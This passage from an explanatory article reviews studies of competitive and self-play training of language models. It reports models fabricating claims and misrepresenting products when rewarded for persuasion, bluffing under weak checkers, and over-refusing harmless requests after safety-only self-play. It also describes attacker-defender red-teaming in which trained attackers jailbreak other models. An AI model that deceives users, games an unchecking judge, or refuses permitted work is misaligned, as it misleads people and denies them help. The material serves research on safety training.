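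The VENOM jets still carry a pilot to monitor the agent. The Air Force expects to field more than a thousand uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft over the next decade. If an agent flying one of these aircraft approaches a limit, a safety trip like the X-62A's will have no pilot on board to hand control to.

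## What does competitive training do to the conduct of language models?

A language model does harm through what it writes, so someone has to judge whether a claim is false or an answer is dangerous, whereas a robot's collision shows up in its sensor data. Competition also needs a judge, or referee, to decide who won. The referee is the rules in chess, the customers in a market, and often another language model in safety training.

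The results from racing and driving suggest that competitive training strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded, which experiments on language models can test. If this holds, similar training could produce better reasoning, more misleading advertisements or safer answers, depending on how the winner is chosen.

### Poker in text

A language model writes text a word or part of a word at a time, but self-play can treat a whole reply as one action. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models on three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker (a tiny form of poker with three cards), and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade resources that they value differently. One network plays both sides:

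1. The training program picks a game and gives the model a text description of the position and of its role.
2. The model writes out its reasoning, followed by a move.
3. The program extracts the move, updates the game and asks the same model to reply as the other player.
4. When the game ends, the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. In a draw both get 0.
5. From each player's result, the program subtracts the average that the model has recently scored in that game and role. If the difference is positive, it makes everything that player wrote more likely, reasoning included. If the difference is negative, it makes it less likely.

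Step 5 corrects for advantages such as moving first. If the first player averages 0.4, a win for that player counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their scores on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

The referee in these games is code that applies the rules without checking whether the reasoning is sound. In Kuhn Poker, a player with the worst card can win by betting as if it held the best, so training also rewards successful bluffs.

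Liu and colleagues then gave the models eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table shows average scores. The "imitation" models, included for comparison, learned to copy 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
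| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have been trained to predict text but have had little training in following instructions, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points. The last two had already received further training and gained 2 points or less.

### The game, the opponent or the training?

Training the two Qwen models only to imitate good play, not to win, produced more than half of their gain. For Octothinker, imitation alone produced only 1.2 points of the 8-point gain.

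An opponent that keeps improving seems to help. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the model's win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. Training against an opponent that moved at random failed altogether. In self-play, the model won only 51–52% of games against a slightly earlier copy of itself, so the games stayed difficult.

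Another language model was used to look for three habits of reasoning in the game records and mathematics answers. Late in training, working through cases one by one appeared in 72% of game records and 71% of mathematics answers, while calculating expected values appeared in 78% of game records and 28% of mathematics answers. These habits are plausibly what transfers, but other kinds of reasoning practice might also have spread them.

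A follow-up, *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests that possibility more directly. It used language models to write 26 new zero-sum games. To catch errors, a second model wrote its own version of each game from the same rules, and the program rejected any game whose two versions gave different results. A small model first learned to imitate a larger model's self-play in these games, then continued with its own.

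The researchers also trained models to imitate the same larger model on ordinary problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics, using the same amount of text. The scores are averages over 13 tests.

| Model | Before | Imitation: ordinary problems | Imitation: SPIRAL's three games | Imitation: new games | New games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
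| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Ordinary problems were almost as useful as games for three of the four models, and much more useful than games for Mistral-Nemo. Self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points, far less than imitation had, although a model that has already improved by 17 points may have less left to gain.

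The written reasoning in the game records mattered more than the moves. When Li and colleagues removed the reasoning and kept only the moves, the score of Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 45.5 to 28.8. Increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23, with the amount of training text held constant, raised the average score from 59.1 to 63.5.

Reinforcement learning can also produce such gains without an opponent. *GlyphBench* (2026) cites ViGaL, an earlier project in which training on visual arcade games improved results on tests of mathematics and other subjects. Games therefore appear to help mainly by supplying varied reasoning exercises, and an improving opponent keeps them hard. To measure what competition adds, researchers would have to compare self-play with the same amount of reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, starting from the same model.

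*Stratagem* (2026) gives a reason why training a model only to win may not teach it skills that transfer to other tasks. A model can win at poker by learning that a king beats a queen, which is no use in mathematics. The method therefore gives extra weight to games in which the model's reasoning looks general and adapts as play develops.

### Does bluffing carry over?

Poker and negotiation reward concealment, so training on them might make a model less honest elsewhere. No study seems to have tested this directly. SPIRAL's eight benchmarks and GameSmith's 13 measure knowledge and reasoning, but none measures whether a model tells users the truth or refuses dangerous requests.

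The closest evidence comes from Truth and Deception, a game in which one player tries to mislead the other about which of two statements is true. After SPIRAL trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three other games, the model's win rate in Truth and Deception against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 49.6% to 84.0%.

Much of the increase in win rate may reflect better play in general, because a version of the model trained to follow instructions, with no self-play, already won 75.5%. A single win rate also doesn't separate skill at misleading others from skill at noticing when others mislead, and being able to deceive in a game is different from deceiving a user who has asked a sincere question.

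### Winning customers, voters and followers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, replaced the rules of a game with an audience. Their models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Training worked like this:

1. The model receives a real product description, biography or article and writes two messages about it.
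2. Twenty simulated people, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, compare the messages, give their thoughts and choose one.
3. The program keeps the message that most of them prefer and trains the model to write more like it.
4. In one version, called text feedback, the model also learns to predict what the audience thought.

Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. Models trained with text feedback beat their untrained versions in most comparisons. Llama's win rate was 55.9% in sales and 54.9% in elections, and Qwen's was 57.5% on social media, where 50% means no improvement. People also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 choices between two pitches.

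A separate language model then checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the share of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Task | Problem | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
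| Social media | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One sales pitch, for example, described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is for Qwen on social media. It represents an increase from 17 to roughly 49 flagged posts out of 1,024. Qwen's rise in misrepresentation is about four extra pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. The researchers averaged three runs of the checking model, but this does not measure how much the result would vary if they trained Qwen again.

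Success and harm are also less closely linked than the paper's title suggests. Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales success barely changed (50.1%), but its misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%.

Training on persuasive text might reduce accuracy whatever the audience prefers. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that models became less truthful by a similar amount after training on posts from Moltbook or Reddit. This is only a partial parallel, because El and Zou trained their models on the models' own messages. Their main results compare the trained models with the untrained ones and with each other, which cannot separate the effect of the audience's preferences from that of further training. A comparison with a model trained on a randomly chosen message from each pair would help separate them.

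### An audience is not a rulebook

Three marks in a row win a game of noughts and crosses whatever the player writes about them, but an audience can react only to what it reads. The simulated customers chose between two pitches without seeing the original product description, so they could not penalise an invented feature. Claims that nobody can check leave a gap similar to those that agents have exploited in other environments. Hide-and-seek agents used errors in simulated physics, and a driving policy avoided a red-light penalty by going round the stop line.

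Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found much larger harmful effects on conduct in training without a rival. They trained a model to act as the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. It received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to convince a juror, played by another language model. Its reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

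Qwen3-4B raised a sceptical juror's probability from 10% to an average of 59% before training and 96% after. The number of claims it invented rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on.

Logical argument, coercive language and false information were all among the strategies associated with larger changes in belief. The reward did not depend on which strategy the model used, so training could favour whichever was easiest to learn.

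Some of the invented claims may have been mistakes rather than lies. Wei and colleagues asked versions of a model from different stages of training whether claims the model had invented were true. Later versions were worse at recognising that the claims were false. However, training a model to detect fabrications did not reliably make its arguments more honest.

Combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a small number of honest demonstrations and a penalty for misconduct produced the best balance between persuasion and honesty. The penalty makes honesty a factor in the referee's decision, but it does not cap the number of false claims as a constraint would.

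These results make it hard to blame competition itself for the behavior seen in *Moloch's Bargain*, because approval from an audience that cannot check the facts is enough to encourage false claims. The "competitors" in El and Zou's experiment were also two messages from the same model, and no rival adapted to the learner. Competition between real companies may still matter, because a firm that loses customers to a misleading rival has a reason to train its own model the same way. Isolating the effect of rivalry would require comparing a model trained on choices between two messages with one trained on the same audience's ratings of single messages.

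How well the referee checks matters, but so does how often honest work succeeds. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model can attempt a problem, which earns a reward r if the answer is valid, or bluff for a smaller reward b. If its attempts succeed with probability p, honesty pays more on average when

$$p\,r>b$$

In one experiment, honest attempts had to succeed more than about 81% of the time to earn more than bluffing. A model that had already practised with a checker succeeded 87% of the time and stayed 89–99% honest. Another model had practised with rewards set by a lottery and succeeded only 76% of the time. When it then trained with the checker, its honesty fell to 29%, but recovered to 83% as its success rate rose to 85%. Training with a reliable checker can therefore temporarily encourage bluffing if the model does not yet succeed often enough when it is honest.

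### One side attacks, the other answers

Self-play can also put safety at the centre of the contest. An attacker writes requests designed to get round a model's safety training, a defender answers them, and a judge scores the answers. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, call their version Self-RedTeam. One network plays both roles:

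1. The attacker receives a harmful request or a harmless one that resembles it.
2. It rewrites the request, either to disguise a harmful purpose or to make a harmless purpose look suspicious.
3. The defender answers without access to the attacker's reasoning.
4. A judging model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.
5. The defender gains points for a harmless answer and for refusing only when it should. The attacker receives the opposite score, with an adjustment for keeping the original purpose of the request.

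The harmless requests close an obvious loophole. If every request were harmful, the defender could win by refusing everything.

The researchers prove a safety guarantee for a simplified form of the game:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big]$$

The attacker writes a request, the defender answers it, and a judge scores the answer. Harmful answers score below 0, and a plain refusal always scores 0. At a Nash equilibrium, every answer the defender gives must score at least 0. If the defender gave a harmful answer to some request, the attacker would do best by sending that kind of request every time, and the defender could then improve its score by refusing, which the definition of an equilibrium rules out.

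The guarantee covers only what the judge recognises as harmful, and real training may stop short of an equilibrium, as KataGo's did.

In models that had already had safety training, Self-RedTeam reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95% across 14 safety benchmarks. It also made the models more robust than training on a fixed set of attacks did. Its attacker's requests were 17.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against an unchanging defender.

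Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a contest between an attacker model and a defender model should not be zero-sum. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker instead wins by getting the defender to misjudge a request, either by helping with a harmful one or by deflecting a harmless one.

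AdvGame's judge also compares two answers instead of scoring each one, because language models are better at choosing between answers than at scoring them consistently. Paulus and colleagues report that their defender became both more helpful and harder to attack.

### What the judge leaves out

A third method shows what can happen when the judge considers only safety. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, trained a single network as attacker and defender on 5,000 harmful goals, with no harmless ones. The judge gives each answer a score S from 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance. The rewards are

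$$r_{\text{attacker}}=\frac{S-1}{4},\qquad r_{\text{defender}}=\frac{5-S}{4}$$

A defender that refuses everything earns the maximum reward. The program stores past failures and returns to the hardest ones. The table shows results before and after training.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Success of six types of attack | 39–95% → 1–3% | 32–85% → 1–4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 91.6 → 87.2 | 84.5 → 75.3 |
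| Programming (HumanEval) | 84.8 → 78.0 | 72.6 → 65.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 79.5 → 72.6 | 73.0 → 69.4 |

The gain in safety is large, and the test is more demanding than a tournament against opponents trained for other purposes, because some of the attacks search for weaknesses in the particular model they face. But all three models tested scored lower on all six tests of ability.

The trained models also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in a test of excessive caution. Models with four other defences refused 28% to 36%. Wang and colleagues don't give the rate for the undefended models, so it is unclear how much of this caution came from training.

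The judge in Self-RedTeam penalises needless refusals, and the developers report that these became rare. They also found that training only for success in the game could make the model worse at ordinary conversation, because the judge did not score conversational quality. They therefore added training on conversational answers that the model itself had written, which helped preserve its general abilities.

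The principle about referees fits these results, but it does little to predict what happens to abilities the referee doesn't score. Mathematics scores rose after SPIRAL's games and fell after Wang and colleagues' safety training, although neither referee scored mathematics. A team using competitive training has to measure such side effects separately, and nobody seems to have measured SPIRAL's effect on honesty.

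Using one network as both attacker and defender also teaches it to attack, because the referee rewards successful attacks too. When Wang and colleagues tested their trained network as an attacker, its requests succeeded 59% of the time against GPT-4o and about 32% against Claude 3.5. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write such attacks when prompted cannot be a safe defender. They train two separate networks, so a developer can release the defender and keep the attacker for testing.
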